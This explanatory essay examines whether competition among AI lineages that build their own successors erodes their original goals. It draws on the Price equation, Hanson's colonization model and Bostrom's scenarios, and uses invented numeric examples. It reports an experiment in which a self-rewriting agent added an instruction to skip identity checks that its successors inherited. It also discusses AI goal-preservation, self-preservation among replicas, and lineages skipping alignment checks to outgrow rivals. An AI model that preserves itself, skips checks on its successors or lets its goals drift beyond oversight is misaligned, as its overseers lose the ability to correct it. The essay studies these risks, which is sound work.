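# Whether competition erodes the values of AI systems that build their own successors

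## How values can change from one AI generation to the next

An AI system that can do AI research can help design, train or modify its successor, the system that replaces it. One round of building a successor and handing over to it is a generation, and a system and all its descendants form a lineage. Value erosion is the cumulative loss of the original goals over many generations, driven by competition between lineages. Lineages that devote few resources to preserving their goals may outgrow those that devote more, so that after enough generations little remains of what the first systems valued. Whether this would happen depends on how faithfully goals pass from one system to the next, and on which systems gain the computers and money to build more successors.

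Early forms of this process already exist and are called recursive self-improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system improving the built-in preferences that guide how it learns from data and also revising the procedure by which it makes such improvements. In each cycle the system diagnoses a limitation, proposes changes, evaluates them and implements the accepted ones, sometimes with a human approving the result. A successor may inherit trained parameters, prompts, memories and tools, along with any faults in them. The paper describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a working agent and its own rewriting procedure. Some of the test tasks involved websites that vouch for their own identity, which led the rewriting agent to add a standing instruction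 to skip identity checks. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. Such an instruction is far from a final goal, but the experiment shows how a change can outlast the conditions that produced it.

### Why a system would improve itself and keep its goals

The computer scientist Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves unless their designers counteract the tendency, because they benefit from an improvement throughout their future. A chess-playing robot that finds a better algorithm, for example, plays better chess from then on. But in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that a modification that subtly alters a system's goals could make it behave very badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence.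 His example is an agent that loves books and, through a mutation or malicious suggestion, acquires the goal of burning them. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely and clarify their goals before they change anything.

The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this second aim goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. The aim is instrumental, a means to nearly any end. It covers only final goals, since a sensible agent revises its subgoals all the time. Bostrom thinks that for software that can duplicate itself or switch machines, keeping the goal matters more than the survival of any particular copy. On this account, an AI could accept its own replacement if the replacement kept pursuing the same goal.

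Both authors allow exceptions. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and will almost never affect a decision. It might also adopt a new goal to bargain better, for instance by coming to value keeping promises or taking revenge, and letting others see that it does. Rivals make the last two exceptions more likely, because a system that has to keep up has more reason to save storage, and a visible commitment is only useful when there is someone to bargain with. So competition could lead an agent to change its own goals deliberately, even if it can copy them without error.

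More often, the difficulty is that a better successor is hard to build without changing the goal by accident. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) works through an AI's options. He notes that talk of what an AI wants or fears can be metaphorical, since his argument requires only that the system act as if it had wants and fears. The AI could give its successor a copy of its objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour during training. But training rewards whatever behaviour scores well and does not install the formula as a goal. A system may therefore come to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Salib cites an agent that opened chests with keys in a virtual world. In training there were always more chests than keys, so gathering every key helped it score well. When researchers moved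 it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were worthless.

A goal that a system has learned in this way is spread across billions of parameters, and Salib argues that neither an AI nor its human designers can read it off and paste it into a successor. Exact duplication avoids retraining, but the duplicate is no more capable than the original. If the goal refers to the AI that holds it, as when an AI values only the metal it bends itself, the duplicate is a competitor. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that even a system with many replicas will usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs.

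Salib concludes that an AI of roughly human ability would rather put off improving itself until it knew how to align the result. He grants that an arms race might push such systems ahead anyway, though he expects AIs to find it easier than humans to cooperate and hold back. Verifying that a successor has the intended goals takes time and resources, and a system with competitors falls behind while it does so. Engineers already face a modest version of this problem. *SAHOO* (2026) sets out a framework that monitors drift from the intended goals during repeated self-improvement, adds a training term to preserve safety constraints, and guards against a return to hazardous behaviour. The framework also includes a ratio that weighs gains in capability against losses in alignment.

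### Whose values, and which changes count as losses

Salib's main example separates two losses that discussions of the subject tend to conflate. A factory owner trains an AI on a score that counts paper clips. The AI comes to value bending metal into clip shapes, because that earned the reward, so the owner's goal is already lost in the first generation. The AI then trains a successor on the same score. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster than bending them and comes to value casting. It makes more clips, but it is a failure by the first AI's values because it takes metal away from bending.

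Fidelity, the degree to which a successor has the same goals as its builder, does not ensure good values, because a lineage can copy a bad goal perfectly. If people managed to give the first AI good values, erosion matters to them because the lineage would be losing their values too. If the first AI was already misaligned, people have no stake in preserving its goals, and a lineage that drifted from those goals might turn out better or worse for humanity.

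Value drift is any change of goals across generations, whatever its cause or direction. Some drift is random, because errors in copying and training push different lineages in different directions, and even a lineage with no rivals could lose its goals this way. Erosion requires competition. A firm, a state or an AI may know exactly what it values and still give some of it up to keep up with competitors. The political scientist Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, used the term for a broad mechanism: wherever something of human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice the value. His possible present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. He traced the idea to earlier work by Bostrom, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote of "greedy patterns", and by the economist Robin Hanson,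 who described a future economy of machine agents that loses most of what is not adapted to its markets.

People have on the whole become richer and freer through centuries of economic and military competition, which seems to count against the worry that competition erodes values. Dafoe (2022) answers that life did not obviously improve after earlier technological revolutions, such as the adoption of farming. The gains since the industrial revolution may have come about because machinery made human labour more productive, so that states needed educated, free and supportive citizens in order to be strong. If AI replaces that labour, the same competition could stop rewarding what people care about. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it makes the last two hundred years much less reassuring.

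There are also changes that the earlier agent would welcome. Bostrom distinguishes changing one's values from changing one's beliefs about them; people who come to know themselves better often revise their beliefs about what they want without wanting anything new. He also allows for real changes in values, as when someone who doesn't care much for children decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. An AI whose goal was to do what humans would want on reflection should act differently as it learned more about them, and its goal would stay the same. A natural test is whether the earlier system would approve of the change if it fully understood it. The successor's approval is weak evidence, since a system whose goals have shifted will tend to judge by the new goals. Pu and colleagues favour an external check, in which revisions to a system's behavioural requirements need authorization.

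### Selection and copying in the Price equation

A population of lineages can lose its original goals in two ways. The lineages that kept them can shrink relative to the rest, or the goals can decay inside lineages as each system builds the next. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s for the study of evolution, separates the two exactly. It appears in this form, with slightly different symbols, in Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, as a preliminary to his own model:

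change in mean z = Cov(f / mean f, z) + Σ pᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

The letter i labels a lineage. Its property zᵢ can be anything measurable; here it is the fraction of the original goals that the lineage still has. Mean z is the population average, with each lineage weighted by its share xᵢ of all the systems. Fitness, fᵢ, is the factor by which lineage i multiplies in one generation, and mean f is the average fitness, weighted by the same shares. Cov is covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. It is positive if lineages that kept more of the goals grow faster, negative if they grow more slowly, and zero if there is no such association. In the last part, z′ᵢ is the average of z among the successors that lineage i builds, so z′ᵢ − zᵢ is the change from parent to offspring. The weight pᵢ is the lineage's share after growth, equal to xᵢfᵢ / mean f, and Σ means a sum over all lineages.

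The new mean is Σ pᵢz′ᵢ and the old mean is Σ xᵢzᵢ. If we subtract the old mean from the new one, then add and subtract Σ pᵢzᵢ, we get Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)zᵢ, which equals the covariance, plus Σ pᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ).

The covariance is the effect of selection, which changes the average because some lineages grow faster than others. The sum is the effect of imperfect copying. It uses the shares after growth because a parent with few offspring passes its errors to few, as the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank explains in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011). In living things, copying errors are mostly small and random. Harris points out that an AI might design descendants that have little in common with it after a single generation, so the sum could be far larger for AI lineages.

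If successors copy their builders' goals perfectly, the second term is zero but the first is unaffected. The population's average goal still changes if lineages start with different goals and those goals affect how fast they grow. Competition can also act through the second term, when a lineage skips checks to keep pace with its rivals. The covariance in the first term may be positive if whoever controls the computers prefers systems that have kept their original goals, and selection then preserves those goals.

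Price intended his mathematics to apply "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general", so using it for software does not require an analogy with genes. Some biologists dismiss the equation as a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts the label and takes it to mean that the equation rewrites the total change in an equivalent and more revealing form. He also accepts that the equation alone does not hold enough information to follow a population through many rounds of selection. Forecasting fifty generations ahead therefore requires added assumptions about growth and copying, and the forecast's accuracy depends on them.

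### An invented example with two lineages

In this invented example, two lineages start with equal shares and identical goals. The careful one checks every successor thoroughly and copies its goals perfectly. Checking uses resources, so this lineage grows only 1.8-fold per generation. The careless one doubles each generation, but each successor keeps only 95% of the original goals its builder still had.

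In the first generation the covariance is zero, because the lineages do not yet differ in their goals. The careless lineage ends the round with about 53% of the population, and its 5% loss lowers the average from 100% to 97.4%. From then on selection also lowers the average, because the lineage that has kept more of the goals grows more slowly. In the eleventh generation the average falls by about 3.1 percentage points, 2.3 from copying and 0.8 from selection.

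| Generation | Careful lineage's share | Original goals left in the careless lineage | Average across the population | Average if both grew equally fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 25 | 7% | 28% | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 8% | 54% |

The last column shows the result with copying errors but no difference in growth. Half the population then keeps its goals for good, so the average can never fall below 50%. Over ten generations, then, most of the loss comes from bad copying, while over fifty the growth gap turns a partial loss into a nearly total one. The loss depends heavily on the size of that gap. If care reduced the careful lineage's growth factor by only 1%, to 1.98, about 42% of the original goals would survive after fifty generations instead of 8%.

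Suppose that perfect copying no longer slows growth after generation 10. Both lineages then grow 2-fold and lose no more of their values, and the average stays near 70%. The missing 30% does not come back, because the careless lineage now preserves the 60% it has left. Erosion could therefore be a real danger for a limited time, and the outcome would depend on how much the lineages lose before checking becomes easy.

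This good outcome assumes that goals don't affect growth once perfect copying takes no extra resources. If the careless lineage had come to value growth by then, its share would keep rising even though every copy was perfect, and the average would fall towards 60%.

### The main positions

Disagreement about value erosion is mostly about which of these assumptions would hold. One view is that open competition, especially for the unclaimed resources of space, selects for systems that treat expansion as an end in itself. Others expect the winners to be those who build successors carelessly, whatever their goals, though how much checking gives the greatest advantage is disputed. A third view, which opposes both, is that a system with almost any goal can copy its rivals' best way of gaining power and serve its own goal later, so competition need not make any goal less common. Some writers think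 that the erosion is real and that only binding agreements or a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could stop it. Others accept that values will change but think the new ones may be worth having.

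## The view that open competition selects for expansion above all else

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) offers an economic model of competition for the unclaimed resources of space, which are open to whoever arrives first. In the model, the colonists who reach most of these resources first are those who gave up whatever would have slowed them down. This result is nearly the opposite of what several astronomers, whom Hanson quotes, argued in the 1980s. They thought competition among civilizations would reward restraint. Michael Papagiannis expected only civilizations that gave up material growth to survive the limits of their home systems, and Carl Sagan and William Newman thought aggressive societies would destroy themselves before they could settle much of the galaxy.

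These colonists need not be biological. In a later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that the "seed" a colony sends to another star might hold one mind or the plans for trillions. The seed only has to turn raw material into industry and launch more seeds. The argument therefore applies to lineages of AI systems as well as to people, with each landing and relaunch counting as one generation.

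### Hanson's model of a colonization wave

Stars and other rich sites, which Hanson calls oases, lie scattered through nearly empty space. A seed lands on one and grows a colony, and after s years the colony uses the resources it has accumulated to make new seeds. Each colony chooses s, how far its seeds fly before landing (x), how fast they fly (v) and how well they withstand collisions with dust (hardness). Faster and harder seeds take more resources to make, so the colony can make fewer of them, and fewer seeds survive longer flights. The first seed to land on an oasis gets it. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before landing there, since it is hard to see how anyone could police seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

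The expected number of seeds that a colony delivers to the next region is

G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has left at launch after building its launching equipment. C is the amount needed to make one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. A generation lasts s + x/v years, the time at the oasis plus the time in flight, so the lineage advances at an average speed of x / (s + x/v).

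If colonies at the front each deliver more than one surviving seed, so that G is above 1, some of them could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, or aim a little farther, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This can continue until the front-runners are moving as fast as they can without G falling below 1, and everyone slower has dropped out of the leading group. At a stable front, then, only one of all the seeds launched from an oasis survives, on average, to found another colony. It doesn't matter why some colonists adopt the faster strategy, as long as their descendants keep to it.

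An invented example shows how small differences add up. Two lineages hop 10 light-years at a time at a tenth of the speed of light, so each flight takes 100 years. The first spends 90 years at every oasis, while the second spends 100, using the extra ten on something it values that doesn't help it travel. Both always deliver one surviving seed. After a million years, the first lineage has gone about 52,600 light-years and the second has gone 50,000, reaching that distance 50,000 years after the first did.

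If a constant share of seeds dies per light-year, colonists spread fastest by waiting until growth at their oasis begins to slow, rather than leaving at once. Hanson infers that colonists with these preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has tended to speed up over history, began to slow. They would also give up a great deal to make their seeds tougher, because halving the death rate per light-year reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root. Where a trillion ordinary seeds would be needed, a million of the tougher ones would be enough.

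### Congestion and what the wave leaves behind

Luck separates colonists who follow the same strategy. Some seeds land late or short of their target, and their descendants find that others have already taken some of the oases ahead. Hanson writes Q for the chance that a surviving seed finds a free oasis; it equals 1 at the very front and falls behind it. A colonist there chooses the plan with the highest value of

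G × Q × U

where U is the value the colonist places on a successful landing at the place and time in question. The plan thus weighs the number of seeds delivered, their chance of finding room, and how good the position would be for launching the next generation.

In Hanson's solution to this problem, colonists behind the front stay longer at each oasis. They settle for poorer sites as the good ones fill up, and they have reason to put more resources into finding out which sites are still free. If hardness is fixed, they send more seeds at lower speeds. Each generation falls further behind on average, even though its numbers grow. But these colonists won't accept growth below a certain rate, and some oases never attract anyone. If launching seeds has lowered the growth rate at home, the colonists who remain want to leave as soon as they can.

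Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Most of the colonized volume eventually lies far behind the front, and in the 1998 model it is nearly deserted. The colonists have used up the resources that allow fast growth, and nobody stays to develop the rest because doing so would yield returns too slowly.

He offered this as one explanation of why the sky looks empty. A colonization wave may have passed long ago and missed the solar system. He cites, among other evidence, a survey of 230 sunlike stars in which nearby matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. But he grants that the sky isn't puzzling if colonization waves hardly ever start. The observations therefore give no reason to prefer his model to that simpler explanation.

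In the 2008 chapter, Hanson revised his account of the region behind the front. A colony that launches its seeds may leave behind a few colonists who give up the race. Selection works against this only weakly, because leaving them behind takes so few resources. In the invented example, a lineage that gave up one ten-thousandth of its average speed would be five light-years behind after a million years, which is half of one hop. Hanson also assumes that settlers at a moderately developed oasis can repel invaders with far fewer resources than an invasion takes, so they could hold it indefinitely and spread to deserted neighbours. Regions far behind the front would then be "lively and full", and what happened there would depend on tendencies that the race had barely affected.

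This is a large concession, since those regions make up most of the colonized volume. But the founders' values might not survive there. The settlers descend from frontier colonists, and Hanson expects their behaviour to be somewhat arbitrary because it depends on details that nobody can foresee. For example, they might not want art even though they would have time for it.

Slower colonists with different preferences might also follow the first wave and use what it passed over. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a second wave from the same origin at 79% of the first wave's speed would still cover about half the volume, though without the best oases. Hanson says the failure to consider such waves is perhaps the most serious gap in the 1998 paper. If they are common, a lineage that is outrun would lose some of its resources but not necessarily all of them.

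### What Hanson assumes, and what follows about values

Selection works this way only if colonists' values differ enough, or change often enough to produce differences. Colonists must also be free to act on their values, and descendants must resemble their ancestors over many generations. The 2008 chapter also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is available to nearly everyone, and that developing neighbouring oases together brings few savings. Hanson made a modest claim for the argument, giving at least a 5% chance that these assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. Others have treated the argument as close to a law.

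An agreement among colonists could prevent the race, but Hanson thinks they would have to make it early. While the home system is still growing and innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun anyone who breaks the agreement. Once growth there slows, colonists who left fast enough can't be caught, because no message or weapon can travel faster than light and everyone has the same technology.

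The argument is weak in assuming many generations of selection. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in one voyage. If one could, a few rounds of launches would settle an enormous region, and selection would have little time to work. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) derives physical limits on very fast settlement and considers two groups of the same species racing for the universe. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. The winner is then whichever group started richer, whatever it values. Sandberg also finds that groups do better if they expand slowly nearby at first, then use the resources gained to go far at high speed. This fits Hanson's result that good racers wait before they launch.

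*Against the Empire* (2008) argues against assuming expansion by default, because known physics gives no reason to think interstellar travel will ever be cheap. High costs make a race less likely, but they would rule it out only if no strategy could deliver one surviving seed per colony. Otherwise, a small minority that thought the trip worthwhile would have the frontier to itself. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013), which uses models from ecology, assumes that sustainable colonizers spread much more slowly, if at all. Hanson's argument needs this trade-off between sustainability and speed, but simple ecological models can only suggest that it exists.

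Hanson concluded in 1998 that frontier colonists would "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". But the only preferences in his model are about where and when one's descendants land, so it has no terms for consciousness, pleasure or kindness. The model describes the end of a selection process that he assumes has already run for long enough, and it does not follow a population that starts out caring about art and ends up caring about speed. Hanson gives every colonist behind the front the same preferences, and he lists drift in those preferences among the topics for later work.

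Ten years later he acknowledged that he could say little about the colonists' kinds of minds, music or art. He thought their lives would be as hard as those of wild animals and most people in history, but that they could still find value and happiness in them. He declined to praise or condemn this future because his judgment would depend on the realistic alternatives.

Selection in the model acts on speed, and different motives can produce the same speed. Hanson's notes on method allow for colonists who want to win above all else, and also for colonists with only a fixed tendency to launch a certain number of years after landing. Expansion-maximizing values, which treat growth and resource capture as ends in themselves, would produce frontier behaviour. If its assumptions hold, the model gives good reason to expect that behaviour, but much weaker reason to expect those particular values.

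### Bostrom's hobbyists and mindless outsourcers

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) is about the minds that Hanson left out. Most of its agents are uploads, computer emulations made by scanning human brains. Bostrom calls an agent eudaemonic if it is conscious and devotes some of its resources to things it enjoys for their own sake, such as friendship, games and music. Eudaemonic agents compete with agents that devote all their resources to fitness.

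In Nick Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, the fittest way to live is endless repetitive work that improves some measure of output by a tiny amount. Uploads that take time off earn less and make fewer copies of themselves. The remaining workers may be conscious, but their lives contain little of what makes life worth living.

In the other scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more. An upload that needs arithmetic only now and then finds it cheaper to hire an arithmetic module than to maintain the skill, and the same goes for language. Eventually it hires an executive module that inspects its goals and makes its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves, like people who grow their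 own vegetables as a hobby, lose out to those that outsource. Each purchase is sensible, but after enough of them there may be no conscious being left to benefit from an economy that could be very rich and very intelligent.

The scenario depends on consciousness using resources that a competitor could save by doing without it. Bostrom allows that the most efficient unit might turn out to be about as large as a human mind, because its mathematics, language and executive modules may have to fit one another. He sees no strong reason to expect this, since human minds may be the best design only for brains that cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, likewise counts the fact that we cannot yet become mindless outsourcers among the limits that protect human traits. He compares AIs free of any duty to respect human life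 to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that lost most of their length in a laboratory that supplied everything they needed for copying.

Dafoe explained why competition has left people so much leisure by arguing that industry made human labour valuable. Bostrom's explanation is that population has grown slowly. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and population growth has been limited because most people don't want as many children as they could have and because human reproduction is slow. Selection may already be weakening the first limit. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, have expanded because the average Hutterite woman has nine children. Uploads and AIs would remove the second limit, since a copy is an adult at once and a population could double within days. Even an economy expanding into space at the speed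 of light gains resources only as a power of time, while unchecked copying is exponential. Income would therefore fall until no one could afford further copying, and any spending on enjoyment would leave less for producing descendants.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a signal of fitness, like the peacock's tail, that only the fit have the resources to produce. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, which uploads don't need, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would give more reliable information using fewer resources. Some signals of this kind are also worthless in themselves. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

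Bostrom also thinks accurate copying would not be enough. Error-correcting codes could make random mutations negligible, but new abilities and new combinations of modules might change an agent's character in ways nobody predicted. Even if no agent's character changed, some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply, and their copies would eventually dominate.

Eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted in two ways. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might keep what they have and become an ever smaller share of a growing population. Bostrom counts the second as a disaster too, since the newcomers would have taken resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. He is not sure the first would happen, because eudaemonic agents, though less efficient, could join a winning alliance in an open conflict. If advanced minds can make permanently binding commitments,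 the alliance could not later turn on them.

He presents all of this as possible but does not predict it. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has done so until now. That record is weak evidence, because even if life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to think about the matter would still live on a planet where it survived. He says we have no strong reason to assume that future conditions will favour joyless or unconscious agents, and none to rule it out.

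In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reposted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warns against judging the workers' experience by how we would feel if we had to work constantly. A mind shaped for its job might enjoy it.

### Alexander's argument from Moloch

Hanson and Bostrom write about a remote future, but the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) thinks the same mechanism already operates in schools, markets and governments. In *Meditations on Moloch*, he names it after the god of child sacrifice, borrowing from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. When people compete over one thing, somebody finds a way to do better by giving up something else of value. Those who do so prosper, and the others must follow or be replaced. Once everyone has followed, their relative standing is about what it was before, but the sacrificed value is gone.

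In one of his examples, a few rats arrive on an island full of food and have time to make art. They multiply until the island can support no more. A sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food then loses slightly fewer of its young than the others, and after some generations no rat makes art. In another example, families compete for houses in good school districts. Some send a second parent out to work so they can bid more. Prices rise, and the others have to do the same. Each family ends up with the house it would have had anyway, but with less time for its children.

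Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already destroyed everything people value. Resources sometimes grow faster than the population, as on the island at first. Physical limits can make cruelty inefficient; a slave owner who doesn't let his slaves eat or sleep gets less work out of them. Some competitions reward people for serving human values, since firms need customers and politicians need votes. And people can coordinate, by law or by custom. He expects technology to weaken the first three. Minds that copy themselves would use up spare resources, machines don't need sleep, and once robots do the work, firms have no reason to please workers, who will soon have no money to spend as customers either.

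Critics have replied that the world doesn't look like this. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break, most people in Malthusian traps still have lives outside work, and foragers never quite died out. In a follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, he accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except what the competitors are competing for, but argues that actual competition must be imperfect because much of value remains. This is convincing about the past but may not hold for software agents. Perfect competition requires many sellers of identical goods, free entry, full information and no transport costs, and software agents could come closer to those conditions than people ever have, although whoever owned the computers could still restrict entry. Mowshowitz says that his reassurance would fail against a very powerful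 AI.

History supports him on speed. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an entry on a history blog, points out that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began. Some regions came under pressure, but the world as a whole never reached the Malthusian limit before industrialization. If selection takes thousands of years, something else will probably intervene first, but that is less reassuring for agents whose generations last days.

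*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* instead objects that the pessimism comes from assuming wholly selfish agents, and that making them only 95% selfish would go a long way towards removing it. A little goodwill can get a fixed group of people out of many traps. It helps less under selection, because the outcome then depends on whether agents with goodwill leave as many descendants as agents without it.

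### From worse lives to lost values

In the housing example, everyone is worse off, but nobody's values have changed. The parents still want time with their children, and a law banning second jobs would let them have it back without hurting their chances of getting a house. Only their behaviour has changed, so a Price equation written for what parents care about would show no change. But among the rats, the artists have left fewer descendants, and eventually there may be no rats that want to make art, in which case easing the competition would not bring that desire back.

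Alexander moves between these cases without distinguishing them. To explain what spare resources do, he imagines that rats that have given up art are blown to an empty island, where they start making masterpieces again. They could do so only if they had wanted to all along. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith makes the related complaint that the essay doesn't adequately separate races that hurt every participant from contests in which good values are themselves a handicap.

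A sacrifice leads to a loss of values only if agents who refuse it lose descendants or resources, not just status or comfort. A family that won't take a second job gets a worse house, but it still raises children, who may come to share its priorities. The sacrifice must also keep bringing an advantage as less of the value remains. Hanson's stay-put colonists show how this second condition can fail. Once a lineage spends very little on something, cutting the rest brings almost no advantage, so a trace of the original value can last for a very long time. That trace may be enough to start from if competition ever eases, though it is close to nothing compared with what might have been.

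The winners' values must also be heritable. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, Christians who try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculate that if they start as 2% of the population and have eight children per family while others have two, they will be half the population within three generations. But by the movement's own account, 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, a couple with eight children would pass the faith on to fewer than two of them, and the movement would shrink. Supporters expect to keep more of their children in the faith. Still, the example shows that poor copying can stop expansionist values from spreading as easily as any others. Expansionist AI systems that copied their goals exactly would not face this limit.

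Competition can also erode values before it eliminates anyone. Bostrom notes that a power that expects to fall behind may cut back on things it enjoys well before that happens. People can usually reverse such cuts because they still want what they gave up. An AI that builds its successor while the cuts are in force might not be able to. It may still value what it gave up, but it designs and trains the successor for work in which that value plays no part, so the successor may never acquire it. A concession meant to be temporary could then pass down a lineage, as the instruction to skip identity checks did in the Hyperagents experiment, unless somebody spent the resources to check.

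## The view that careless builders of successors win

An AI system that checks its successors' goals builds them more slowly, and a rival that doesn't care what its successors value can skip the checks. A 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong uses this difference to argue that competition may keep shaping values indefinitely, even among systems that plan much further ahead than people do. The post calls values and competition "coupled" while this continues, and puts the probability that they will stay coupled at more than 30%.

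In Hanson's and Bostrom's scenarios, the losers fall behind because they won't give up something they enjoy, such as leisure. Here they fall behind because they care about preserving their goals in their successors, whatever those goals are. A lineage that wants to protect poetry and a lineage that wants to make paper clips have the same handicap if both insist on faithful successors. The argument therefore applies to single-minded systems with bad goals as much as to systems with good ones.

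### Why imitating a rival may not be free

The argument starts from the claim that some values help an agent compete. An agent that likes hard work, for example, may gain more resources than one that prefers leisure. The usual reply is that a far-sighted agent that prefers leisure could work as hard as its rival until the competition ended, then spend its gains on leisure. This is called strategy stealing. If it always worked, an agent's goals would not affect its chances of winning.

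But strategy stealing helps an agent only if whoever eventually uses the resources still wants what that agent wanted. An AI that has rebuilt itself many times can rely on this only if every successor was faithful, and making successors faithful takes effort. An agent that is content for any successor to have power has much less to check, so it can try new designs sooner and accept ones that a more careful agent would reject.

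The author applies this to more than building new systems. An agent that fears new experiences might change its values will avoid some of them, as when devout people avoid learning things that could disturb their faith, and it may gain less knowledge and power. An agent that doubts its copies' loyalty will make fewer copies. Many countries have lost control of their colonies, but some of those colonies became very influential, and the author counts that influence towards the parent country. This last example works only if the parent is content with any powerful offspring, because a country that wanted obedient colonies gained nothing it valued from the success of those that broke away.

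This view depends on checking being expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes two situations in which human correction of AI fails. In one, checking is possible but costs more than it is worth, as when a firm would have to audit every line of a huge AI-written program. In the other, checking is impossible on any budget, because the results take too long to appear or the work is too complex for anyone to assess. Firms can make checking far cheaper by having AI systems check each other, but the paper predicts that alignment will drift faster when they do, so cheaper checks may not improve fidelity much.

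Steering behaviour through many generations of AI systems would presumably also be harder than steering one system, which is already difficult. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will never assist with certain actions. Each system would have to refuse to help build the next one unless it carried the same guarantee. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the guarantee, the chance that it survived fifty handovers would be about 60%.

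### How much fidelity competition rewards

The post calls an agent autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-making", if its actions can be expected to increase the number and influence of agents similar to it. An agent may qualify whatever its motives, whether it wants powerful descendants, wants only paper clips, or follows strict moral rules. The most successfully autopoietic agents will therefore control the future by definition, but it remains an open question how closely their successors will resemble them.

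Checking that successors resemble their builders slows growth, so lineages that check less have an advantage. But a lineage with faithful successors also leaves more descendants of its own kind, which favours more checking. Competition should therefore select an intermediate level of fidelity, at which further checking would lose as much in growth as it gained in faithful descendants. That level could be close to perfect fidelity if good checks slowed growth little enough. If fidelity stays below the maximum, errors will keep producing new values for selection to act on.

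The author's historical evidence is that the most powerful societies today are not those that work hardest to keep their members' values fixed. This evidence is weak because open societies differ from authoritarian ones in many other ways that affect their power.

An invented example shows how the two pressures combine. Suppose a lineage doubles each generation if it spends nothing on checking, and any spending on checks reduces its growth in proportion:

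growth = 2 × (1 − cost)

For simplicity, a successor either keeps its builder's goals intact or loses them, and fidelity is the share of successors that keep them. Growth times fidelity is the rate at which faithful successors multiply. The last column compares the number of faithful successors with the size of a line that started out equal, puts no resources into checking successors and accepts them all.

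| Share of resources spent on checking | Fidelity | Growth in successors with intact goals | Their number after 50 generations, relative to the line that accepts any successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.80-fold | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.86-fold | 3% |
| 15% | 0.999 | 1.70-fold | 0.03% |

An agent that cares about its goals does best with moderate checking. The most careful lineage keeps its goals in 95% of its descendants, compared with 36% for the moderate one, but it has so few descendants that fewer of them in total share its goals. The agent that accepts any successor counts all of its descendants as successes, and its line doubles. After fifty generations, the best of the goal-keeping lines is about 3% of its size. More time would widen the gap. Harris proves, for his model of self-designing AIs, that a group with a higher long-run growth rate eventually takes over the whole population,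 however small the difference.

Biologists use the same arithmetic for viruses and other replicators that make many copying errors. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) analyses a fast-copying sequence that competes with a large group of slower mutants. The fast sequence's effective fitness is its copying rate times its chance of producing an exact copy. The mutants count as a single type, so a miscopied mutant is still a mutant, and the group's fidelity is 1. A 20-unit sequence that copies itself five times as fast as the mutants still loses to them if its accuracy falls below about 92% per unit.

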